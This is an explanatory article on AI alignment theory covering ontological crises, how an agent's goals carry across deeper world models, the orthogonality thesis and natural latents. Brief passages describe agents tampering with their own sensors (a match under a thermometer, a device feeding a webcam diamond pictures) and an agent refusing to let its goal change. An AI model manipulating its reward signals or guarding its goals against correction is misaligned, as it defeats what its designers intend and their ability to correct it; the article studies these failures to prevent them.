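# Natural Abstractions and the Stability of Goals as World Models Deepen

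## Goals, world models and the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, such as tree, gear or temperature. It comes from AI alignment, the field that works on making artificial agents pursue what people want. The hypothesis matters for goals because an agent's goals refer to things in the world through its concepts, and those concepts change as the agent learns. When they change, a goal might keep its meaning, lose it, or come to mean something else without anyone noticing.

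An agent has the task of keeping a room at 20 °C. In its first world model, every room has a temperature, which rises when a heater is on and falls when a window is open. Temperature is basic in this model, so it isn't explained in terms of anything else. (Physicists once treated heat as a basic substance. *Heat vs. Motion*, an essay on reductionism, describes the "caloric fluid" that supposedly flowed from hot objects to cold ones, and how controversial the rival idea of heat as motion once was.) Then the agent studies physics and learns that the air in the room is made of about $10^{27}$ moving, colliding molecules. Its new model includes a position and a velocity for each molecule but no temperature, although the agent's goal still refers to temperature.

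The example closely resembles one in de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In de Blanc's example, programmers define an agent's temperature goal in terms of moving atoms, but the agent later adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

An agent's *world model* is its internal account of what exists and how those things behave, which it uses to predict and plan. The model's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it treats as existing. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, compares an ontology to a database schema, which fixes what kinds of entry are possible before anyone enters data. A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that the agent infers and never observes directly. For example, an agent sees thermometer readings $o$ and infers the temperature $T$ from them.

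A *utility function* gives each outcome a score, and here the score depends on the latent. It could be $U(T) = -(T-20)^2$, which is highest at exactly 20 degrees. The agent picks the action $a$ with the best expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(T) \mid o, a\,]$$

Human goals seem to have this form too. As Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, people care about trees, cars and other people. These are latents in human world models, and nobody cares about quantum states directly.

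After the physics lesson, the agent's model contains a molecular state $x$ but no $T$, so $U$ has no input. The agent needs a function $f$ that turns $x$ into a temperature, so that it can score the room by $U(f(x))$. Physics provides a good one, because in a gas at equilibrium the average energy of a molecule's random motion through space is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$, with $k$ a constant and $T$ in kelvin. Re-attaching a goal to the concepts of a new model is called *rebinding*. Even in this easy case, $f$ has to count only random motion, because an agent that attached its goal to plain molecular speed would mistake a strong wind for a slight rise in temperature.

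An agent does not have to rebind at all. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that it consists of jiggling particles. They could conclude that heat never existed and stop caring, or they could conclude that heat is real and has parts. Both responses are internally consistent and compatible with the physics. The entry recommends the second as a default.

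A programmer might hope to avoid the whole problem by writing the goal in terms that cannot change. The agent's own sensory inputs are a candidate, because the set of possible thermometer readings stays the same whatever the agent learns about heat. De Blanc considered this and found it unsatisfactory: a reading is only a proxy for the state of the room, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the proxy. (It could hold a match under the thermometer.)

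The opposite approach is to define the goal in terms of the most fundamental physics from the start, but nobody knows what that physics is. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. Diamond is carbon, a carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something unknown.

### Refinement, correction and expansion

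An *ontology shift* is any change in the concepts that make up a world model. The move from temperature to molecules is one fairly mild kind.

It is a *refinement*, in which the new model explains the same observations by deeper variables and leaves the old predictions intact. Such refinements are common in everyday life. When people put wood under a microscope and found that it consists of cells, they learned something new about trees. As Wentworth remarked in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, they did not decide that trees had never existed and that forests were full of "cell-trees" instead.

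A *correction* changes the old predictions because the old model was wrong. De Blanc's agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and wants to be at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five places. The old model predicted that three steps from the left end would bring the agent to its goal, but they leave it one place short. The agent now has to decide whether it wanted "the end" or "the fourth place", which were the same spot in its old model. Most people would say that it should still head for the right-hand end.

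In an *expansion*, the new model adds possibilities that the old one did not contain. For example, American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, without limit. The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether a farmer could forbid flights overhead. Under the old concept of ownership he could, but people had adopted that concept before the question mattered. Lawmakers eventually changed the concept.

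Changes of theory often keep some of the old beliefs and discard others. When astronomers put the Sun at the centre, they kept the prediction that it rises every morning but discarded the belief that it travels round the Earth. Someone who wants to wake at sunrise can ignore this change, but it matters to someone whose goal involves the Sun's path around the Earth.

### What the hypothesis says

Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the idea of a natural abstraction in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He started from the observation that neural networks trained only to predict their data often contain a simple internal marker for "tree", sometimes a single neuron, although a model could in principle predict a forest perfectly without one by simulating every molecule. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" summarises whatever about a clump of matter is relevant far away from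 it. The exact positions of molecules in the trunk do affect a distant observer, but the random motion of the air in between obscures the effect. Much less information gets through, so it makes sense for any predictor with limited computing power to store that information and drop the rest. Wentworth added that for an abstraction to count as natural, the summary should not depend much on what exactly "far away" means.

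The hypothesis, as stated more fully in the 2021 post, is that minds of many different designs will end up reasoning about the world with roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are the concepts people typically use. The post splits the hypothesis into three claims.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters at a distance. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but predicting the gearbox takes only the gear's angle of rotation. A gas shows why such summaries might be common. If balls bounce without friction in a closed box, any small uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, until an observer can say nothing about individual balls. Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box, so those three quantities are the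 summary. They are also enough to work out the temperature, which suggests that the heating agent's original concept was more than an accident of how it first learned physics.

*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately these summaries. Wentworth considered this the most mathematical of the three and hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, while admitting to not yet knowing what the theorems should say. (The later theory of natural latents is an attempt at them.)

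*Human-compatibility* is the claim that the summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. It could be false even if the rest of the hypothesis is true. The world might compress neatly, and all capable minds might agree on how, yet human languages might have no words for the resulting concepts.

An abstraction can be natural without being universal. In the discussion of the post, Wentworth gave the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, which would have no concept of snow. The claim is that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different versions of it, and a listener can learn the word from a few examples. For goals, this discreteness is perhaps the most useful part of the idea, because a slightly inaccurate pointer would still pick out the right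 concept.

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that the gaps matter so much, and separated two versions of the hypothesis. In the "useful" version, low-dimensional summaries exist and help with prediction. In the "unique" version, there is also only one natural set of these summaries, so people and machines end up with the same one. The commenter accepted the useful version but thought the unique one mostly false, citing differences between languages, cultures and schools of science. Some ancient cultures lacked the number zero, and we may likewise lack concepts that a more capable mind would find obvious.

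### Orthogonality, and an objection to it

The other idea in this debate is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) stated and named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake, can be combined with any level of intelligence. The philosophers Müller and Cannon note that the thesis supplies a premise needed to argue that superintelligent AI is an existential threat, namely that such a system would not automatically be ethical.

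Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, an arbitrarily intelligent agent could exist with any goal that makes computational sense. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be contorted or handicapped, so the only difficulty in pursuing the goal is the difficulty of the goal itself. In the standard illustration, if rich aliens paid a million dollars per paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that simply wants paperclips has the same problem to solve. Neither form covers every apparent goal. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be an idiot!"

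Taylor offers a way to make the strong form more exact. Measure complexity by length of code. Then the strong form implies something like

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant},$$

with no cost for particular pairings of goal and intelligence.

Taylor thinks this is false, and one of the arguments concerns ontology. More intelligent agents tend to move to more realistic ontologies, and a utility function is most naturally written in terms of some ontology. So when intelligence changes, the terms available for stating goals change too, which makes intelligence and goals correlated. An agent could try to translate its old goal into the new ontology, but Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method and suspects that any method would involve unnatural "warps". On this view, paperclips are a goal for minds of about human level, and fit worse and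 worse into the ontologies of smarter ones. Taylor's main target is the strong form, though the argument might also count against the weak one if some values turn out to be incompatible with any realistic ontology. Taylor says that a satisfactory way of translating goals between ontologies would defeat the argument.

This objection is forceful partly because it avoids the usual reason for expecting goals to last, which is that agents protect them. An agent that wants paperclips will see that giving up the goal leads to fewer paperclips, and so will refuse to change it. But an agent's concepts can shift because it has learned some physics, without the agent choosing to change its goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues along these lines that a general AI's final goal could change as it learns more about the world.

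A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), bases the objection on efficiency. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that such an agent would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire, and might lose in competition to agents that don't need to.

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reply. In Taylor's terms, an agent that carries a goal across an ontology shift needs a bridge from the new model back to the old concept, and the length of that bridge adds a term to the sum. If the concept is an arbitrary feature of the old model, the bridge may be long, which makes the strong form of orthogonality harder to defend. But if the concept is a natural abstraction, the improved model will contain it anyway. An agent that knows about molecules still cannot track $10^{27}$ of them,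 so it will keep using temperature to predict the room's behavior. The bridge is then little more than a pointer to a variable that the agent already computes. This argument, like Wentworth's original one, depends on the agent having limited computing power.

The same reasoning offers hope for alignment. If machines trained to predict the world acquire human concepts without being taught them, people can state goals in those concepts and expect machines to understand. *Alignment By Default* describes an optimistic route in which a system first learns to predict and, in doing so, picks up a simple representation of what people value. Later training on rough data about human wishes attaches to that representation. Wentworth gave the whole route about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

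### What the evidence has to settle

Both the reply and the hope depend on several things at once, and the heating agent is enough to pull them apart.

The agent's successor might describe the air with variables that predict just as well but none of which corresponds to temperature. Whether this can happen is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one about trained networks.

Convergence of concepts does not by itself settle what a goal attaches to, or what happens to the goal when the agent's world model is corrected or expanded. The agent and its owner could have exactly the same concept of temperature while the agent's goal is attached to the thermometer reading. The concept could also split. Arbital mentions people who had lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace and who, on learning the difference, would have to decide which of the two they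 had valued.

A goal of holding a room at 20 °C uses the same latent variable as a goal of holding it at 80 °C, which would kill anyone inside, so whatever keeps one goal stable will presumably keep the other stable too. Some of the things people care about most, such as justice, may also be less natural as concepts than temperature or paperclips.

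## Procedures for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

The heating agent's function $f$, which turned molecular states into temperatures, came from physics. De Blanc wanted a general procedure that would find such a function for any pair of world models, so that nobody would have to work it out by hand.

The procedure is for agents whose utility function scores the states of an ontology and that can replace that ontology with a better one. Agents with a fixed ontology don't need it, though de Blanc thought such agents could not be very powerful. Agents that care only about their own sensory inputs don't need it either. De Blanc expected people to build agents that do, because people want particular things to happen in the world. People can write a utility function by hand only over an ontology they understand, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned for itself.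 The programmer would therefore score the states of a simple, hand-made ontology, and the procedure would carry those scores to every other ontology the agent might adopt, ideally before anyone switched the agent on.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc worked with *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to another hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol whose probability depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix $A$ holds the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The old ontology $O_0$ and the new ontology $O_1$ can have different numbers of states, but they have the same actions and sensor symbols.

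The map runs from the new model to the old one:

$$\phi: O_1 \to O_0, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

The agent scores a new state by looking up the score of the corresponding old state. Often no single old state fits, so $\phi$ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their scores weighted by those probabilities.

Such a map should depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are identical apart from labels, it should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. De Blanc made this measurable by adding a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and requiring each model to simulate the other. Suppose the agent is in some new state and takes action $x$. It can predict the next state directly with $T_1^x$. It can also translate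 its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back, which gives $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$. The two predictions should agree, and so should the two models' predictions about sensor symbols. The procedure therefore picks the maps that minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

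Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, apparently a slip, since the matrices would then have the wrong sizes. The version here follows the description in words.)

The utility function does not appear in this formula, so the same map can be used for any goal the agent has. It also means that the search gives no extra weight to accuracy on the states that the goal depends on.

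De Blanc tested the procedure on the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. A program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place had no single counterpart, so the map split it almost evenly between the two old inner places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so its new utility is the same, as most people would expect.

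The example is favourable because the agent can see the right end, so the sensor terms alone are enough to match the right end in the old model with the right end in the new one. The inner places all look alike, so matching them is less clear-cut. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would assign full utility to the new second place and about half to the middle, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

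De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It does not cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or agents whose sensors or motors change. The program also converged on several different local optima, so an agent that stopped at a poor one could end up with a different goal. De Blanc suggested that, instead of using separate models, one might give the agent a single large model with scores for only some of its states and let it generalise to the rest. De Blanc left open how the agent should generalise and how people do it.

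*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an exact match between ontologies instead of an approximate one. In the paper, an ontology $\lambda$ describes each possible course of events $\xi$ by a list of numbers, one per feature. A *linear ontology translation* from $\hat\lambda$ to $\lambda$ is a linear map $\Psi$ with $\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi)$ for every $\xi$. If such a map exists from the new ontology to the old, any goal stated in the old features carries over without error. The definition does not guarantee that one exists, but the theorems in the next section give conditions under which one does.

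### Splitting possibilities and adding new ones

Decision theorists found a related problem while studying belief. Ordinary Bayesian learning only eliminates possibilities, and it has no rule for an agent that thinks of a new one.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a procedure for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. In their framework, a state of the world specifies which known consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would do.

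Under their rule, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a filmgoer thinks tonight's film is a thriller with probability 0.6 and a comedy with probability 0.4, then realises it could also be a drama. If the filmgoer gives drama a probability of 0.2, thriller falls to 0.48 and comedy to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at three to two. If the filmgoer instead realises that films differ in the difficulty of their language, "thriller" splits into an easy and a difficult version, whose probabilities must add up to the old 0.6.

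The utility function is even more stable. The new one agrees with the old one about every old consequence and every lottery over old consequences. But this follows from an axiom that Karni and Vierø call invariant risk preferences, under which growing awareness doesn't change how the agent ranks such lotteries. They thus assume that goals survive and derive what else must be true if they do. Their theory also doesn't determine how probable a new possibility is, or how much the agent will value a new consequence. Columbus could weigh reaching India against drowning, but had assigned no value to finding a continent. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2014) let an agent anticipate discoveries and attach a utility to consequences that it cannot yet describe.

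Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the rule about probabilities fails in general. In their example, a filmgoer knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded. When the filmgoer realises that a film's language can be easy or difficult, they expect easy language, which they associate with thrillers, and so become more confident that the film is a thriller. The old possibilities have only been split, yet the ratio of their probabilities has changed, and the filmgoer seems rational. Adding new possibilities can have the same effect. Someone who sees their partner enter a friend's house, after the partner had claimed to be working late, may suspect an affair until another friend mentions that the two could be planning a surprise party.

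A defender could say that two things happen here, first a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then an ordinary change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing would prompt the second step. They also tried a weaker rule, which keeps the old probabilities fixed only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true:

$$P^+(A \mid T^*) = P(A)$$

For the new genre, $T^*$ is "thriller or comedy". When a discovery only splits existing possibilities, $T^*$ covers all of them, so the weaker rule is equivalent to the old one and the same filmgoer violates it. They leave open whether the weaker rule holds when possibilities are added. They think the old rule fails because a new distinction changes how every old proposition relates to the others, which leaves no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. The old rule still holds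 when the discovery is irrelevant to the possibilities being compared.

So an ontology shift that splits possibilities more finely is not necessarily a refinement, since old predictions may change. An agent with an unchanged utility function could then start to act quite differently. A more basic gap is that in Karni and Vierø's theory the new list of consequences always contains the old list, whereas the heating agent's new physics has no entry for temperature. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory of how the possibilities themselves change has to come before any rule for extending beliefs to them. A rule for extending goals seems to need such a theory first too.

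### Goals about sensory input

A goal about sensory inputs never needs to be mapped from an old model to a new one. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, and it maximises the values arriving on a reward channel. It can replace a hypothesis that resembles classical physics with one that resembles quantum physics and keep the same goal, because it uses only the hypotheses' predictions about its inputs, and those always have the same format.

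A goal defined over sensor data has the problem already seen with the thermometer. Arbital points out that an agent told to seek pictures of diamonds can build a device that seizes its webcam and shows it pictures. A smaller problem is that a score for the bits from one webcam doesn't apply to the bits from a better one, so even this goal needs a translation when the sensors change.

### The diamond maximiser

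In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as it could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. He chose a goal with as little philosophy in it as possible to isolate the difficulty of making an agent care about the outside world.

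The designers may still not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they do, they have to find carbon inside whatever model the agent has learned, and AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Arbital describes one that predicts the webcam feed by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation is trying to predict the same feed, so any concept of diamond would be somewhere in the civilisation's thoughts.

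Yudkowsky's entry tries to remove both obstacles by restricting the agent's hypotheses. A variant of AIXI considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, with each atom labelled by type, so counting diamond is easy. But the real universe contains nuclei and quantum fields, which none of the agent's hypotheses contain. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the universe it believes exists outside that computer, and nobody can say what it would do in the real universe.

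In effect, the agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. An agent that assigned zero probability to universes made of quarks would behave the same way as one that believed in them but scored them all equally.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of getting an agent to do this the *utility rebinding problem* and offers no formula for solving it. The entry suggests starting with *multi-level maps*, in which an agent thinks about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, adds that the levels don't line up perfectly and may contradict one another. An agent with such a map would probably meet the rebinding problem long before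 it discovered new physics, because it would have to rebind its goal whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

One hope in the entry resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the agent's hypotheses were written in a rich language of objects, causes and categories, the best explanation of its observations might already include diamond as a category. The designers would still need a way to identify that category, perhaps as the cause of pictures of diamonds, and to identify it again each time the agent's model changed.

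A commenter under the entry objected that the problem comes largely from the example, since everyone agrees that writing a goal directly into a hand-made ontology won't work. A realistic agent would learn what "diamond" refers to from evidence, and it could use the same learning mechanism under its new physics. This is a good reason not to treat the classical-atom agent as a forecast, but it assumes that the mechanism would find the same thing again in the new model, which is much of what the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to establish.

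### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's proposal for rescuing a utility function applies once an agent knows how its old and new models connect. If $X$ turns out to consist of $Y$, the agent should by default value $Y$ as it valued $X$.

Giving up on warmth would be just as consistent, so the rule needs support from something other than consistency. The argument for it is addressed to people who are still undecided. They can ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the physics of warmth and nobody had told them to despair over it.

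The rule becomes more complicated when the old model was wrong. Suppose people believed in caloric fluid and held an explicit theory that caloric made warm things good. Applying a rescue mechanically would mean finding the real thing closest to caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attaching that feeling to the new physics. But not every explicit theory grew out of a factual mistake. Someone who believes in private property and learns that bodies constantly exchange atoms with the air could keep the theory and decide that ownership of atoms is a bit loose. The entry leaves open which theories an agent should keep.

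People can go back in this way because they had feelings about warmth before they had theories of it. If an artificial agent's goal consists only of a formula about caloric, the agent may have nothing earlier to return to. It could use its designers' intentions instead, but only if it had a reason to consult them.

### Extending concepts that break down

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford before moving to the company Aligned AI, treats all such changes as one phenomenon. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, he defines *model splintering* as what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* as the work of extending those concepts past the point where they break down. The cases lie on a continuum, from whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour to changes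 in basic physics.

Armstrong's formalism resembles de Blanc's. A model is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values, and a translation connects the features of two models so that their distributions can be compared. If the distributions agree exactly, the new model is a pure refinement of the old one. For example, a model of identical bouncing atoms can reproduce the ideal gas laws, which relate pressure, volume and temperature. If the atoms are of different kinds, the old laws are slightly wrong, and the shift to the new model is partly a correction. Armstrong doubts that the formalism is useful for more than organising one's thoughts, and expects experiments to matter more.

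A concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and the felt sensation of heat. The heating agent's owner may never have had to choose between them, but a dry room and a humid room at 20 °C feel different.

A system can use data to work out which candidates are worth considering. In one of Armstrong's examples, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Expression and text always match in these pictures, so the reward could be about either one. Then the system gains the ability to change the text, and the two may no longer match. Armstrong wants the system to notice this and produce both candidates. It doesn't need to consider every possible way of dividing the picture into features, because it can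 learn from new unlabelled pictures which features vary separately.

The agent then has to choose or compromise. Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture with diminishing returns, such as adding the logarithms of the candidate utilities. If an agent can spend a share $s$ of its resources on one candidate and the rest on the other, and each utility is proportional to spending, it maximises

$$\log s + \log(1-s)$$

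and spends half on each. Simply adding the utilities would usually lead it to spend everything on one. The method fails when the candidates are direct opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the example of someone who wants a high bank balance, which fits both "always high" and "high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then low". Armstrong's answer is to ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behavior points to one. That is sensible, but it relies on a prior judgement about which features are relevant, and Armstrong accepts that people are supplying that judgement.

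Armstrong knows of no theory showing that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. Extrapolation is easiest when the everyday concept approximates something simple, as often happens in physics, but human values may not have a simple underlying form.

A commenter on an earlier essay of Armstrong's about ontological crises denied that the agent would have one. The commenter argued that if designers specify an agent's prior (its starting probabilities over hypotheses) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never leave that ontology. When it meets surprising evidence, it will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, model the new facts using the old ontology's concepts. Its utility function still applies unchanged. The classical-atom agent with its imaginary computer behaves this way.

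This reply seems right about agents of that design, and it narrows the range of agents that need de Blanc's procedure. But as the commenter noted, the unchanged utility function may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. The commenter also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an advanced agent by writing its prior and its goal in one ontology. If an agent instead learns its concepts as it goes, it is again an open question whether its goal will change with them.

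### The rebinding problem

An agent can fail to rebind its goal because its mechanism for doing so is missing or faulty. It might drop its concern for warmth on finding only particles in its new model, as some people despair on hearing that the universe is nothing but atoms. One safeguard is to have the agent ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, but this requires a concept of a programmer, which Arbital notes may break in the same shift. If the agent's instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't identify them.

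Even a procedure that works well can find several equally good ways to carry a goal into the new model. When the diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it also learns that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more of them than usual. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and radioactive. The old goal didn't distinguish the two kinds, so it doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have many of the parts of a human mind but not all of them. More facts about chimpanzee brains don't settle that question. People answer it using a wide range of other values, which an agent that had learned only the word "person" would lack.

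Happiness could be even harder to carry over. A complete model of the brain might contain one process that produces pleasant sensations, another that registers that things are going better than expected, and a third that lets people notice and report that they are happy. These mostly occur together in ordinary life, so the old concept fits all of them about equally well. An agent that could produce each one separately would have to choose which to count as happiness.

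## Theorems on when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

De Blanc's procedure searches for the best map between two world models, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures, in which case there may be no good map between them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions on a latent variable under which every other model in a broad class must contain the same information.

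### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two *observables*, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be the air in two corners of a room. An observable can be large and detailed, down to the position of every molecule. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values:

$$P_A[X_1, X_2] = P_B[X_1, X_2]$$

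Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else, and can explain the two observables by different latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If it is, anyone who knows the value of $\Lambda^B$ can in principle work out the value of $\Lambda^A$.

Alice could be the heating agent before its physics lesson, and Bob the same agent afterwards. Since the two must agree about the observables, this setup describes a refinement and does not cover a lesson that changes what the agent expects to find in the two corners.

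### Mediation and redundancy

Both latents have to satisfy *mediation*, which means that the observables are independent for anyone who knows the latent:

$$P[x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda] = P[x_1 \mid \lambda]\; P[x_2 \mid \lambda]$$

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two batches of rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Someone who sees a lot of sixes in one batch should expect a lot in the other. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch by looking at the other, so the bias is a mediator between them. A mediator can also contain irrelevant information, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss in addition to the bias.

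*Redundancy* means that each observable is enough to determine the latent without the other:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

In a photograph of a bicycle with a plain green frame, the frame's colour is a redundant latent because any small patch of the frame reveals it. A redundant latent can omit information. Whether the frame is green is also redundant, and so is a constant, which can be worked out from anything. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also have the lighting in common.

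A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. A physicist could estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk. Molecular collisions have scrambled almost everything else, so given the temperature, the state of one chunk doesn't help predict the state of the other. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier presentation of the theory, uses temperature and pressure together as the latent, since the chunks also share a density that depends on both.

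### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only route for information between the observables, so any information that both contain must have gone through it.

The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both are equal to $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, just as two independent dice can always match only if both always land on the same face. So for each value of $\Lambda$ there is only one possible value of $\Lambda'$.

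Any mediator determines every redundant latent. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, where a larger latent contains at least the information in a smaller one. If two agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent therefore determines the other.

### The translatability theorem

If Alice's latent is natural, she has her guarantee. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

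The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition as well as mediation, which makes it natural.

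If Alice uses temperature and Bob uses the complete molecular state of one chunk of gas, Bob may have no variable for temperature, but the theorem ensures that he could compute it. The heating agent's $f$ does this computation. The translation only goes one way, because Alice can't recover the positions of the molecules from the temperature.

The theorem is more useful in practice in one direction than the other. The guarantee for natural latents applies to any Bob who satisfies the assumptions. The converse relies on a Bob who might use an entire chunk of gas as a single concept, which no realistic mind would do. Among minds with limited memory, latents that are not natural might also be translatable, so Wentworth and Lorell state the converse only for the case without further constraints on Bob.

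### Errors in bits

Real latents rarely satisfy either condition exactly. The theory measures the shortfall in bits, using the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$, the average number of bits needed to specify $Y$ once $Z$ is known. It is zero when $Z$ determines $Y$, and one bit when $Y$ is a fair coin toss unrelated to $Z$.

The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is an upper limit on both $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is a limit on $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that the observables still have in common for someone who knows the mediator. The approximate theorem is

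$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but a few lines of algebra are enough, as *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* demonstrates. One way to do it is

$$\begin{aligned} H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) &\le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) \\ &\le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) \end{aligned}$$

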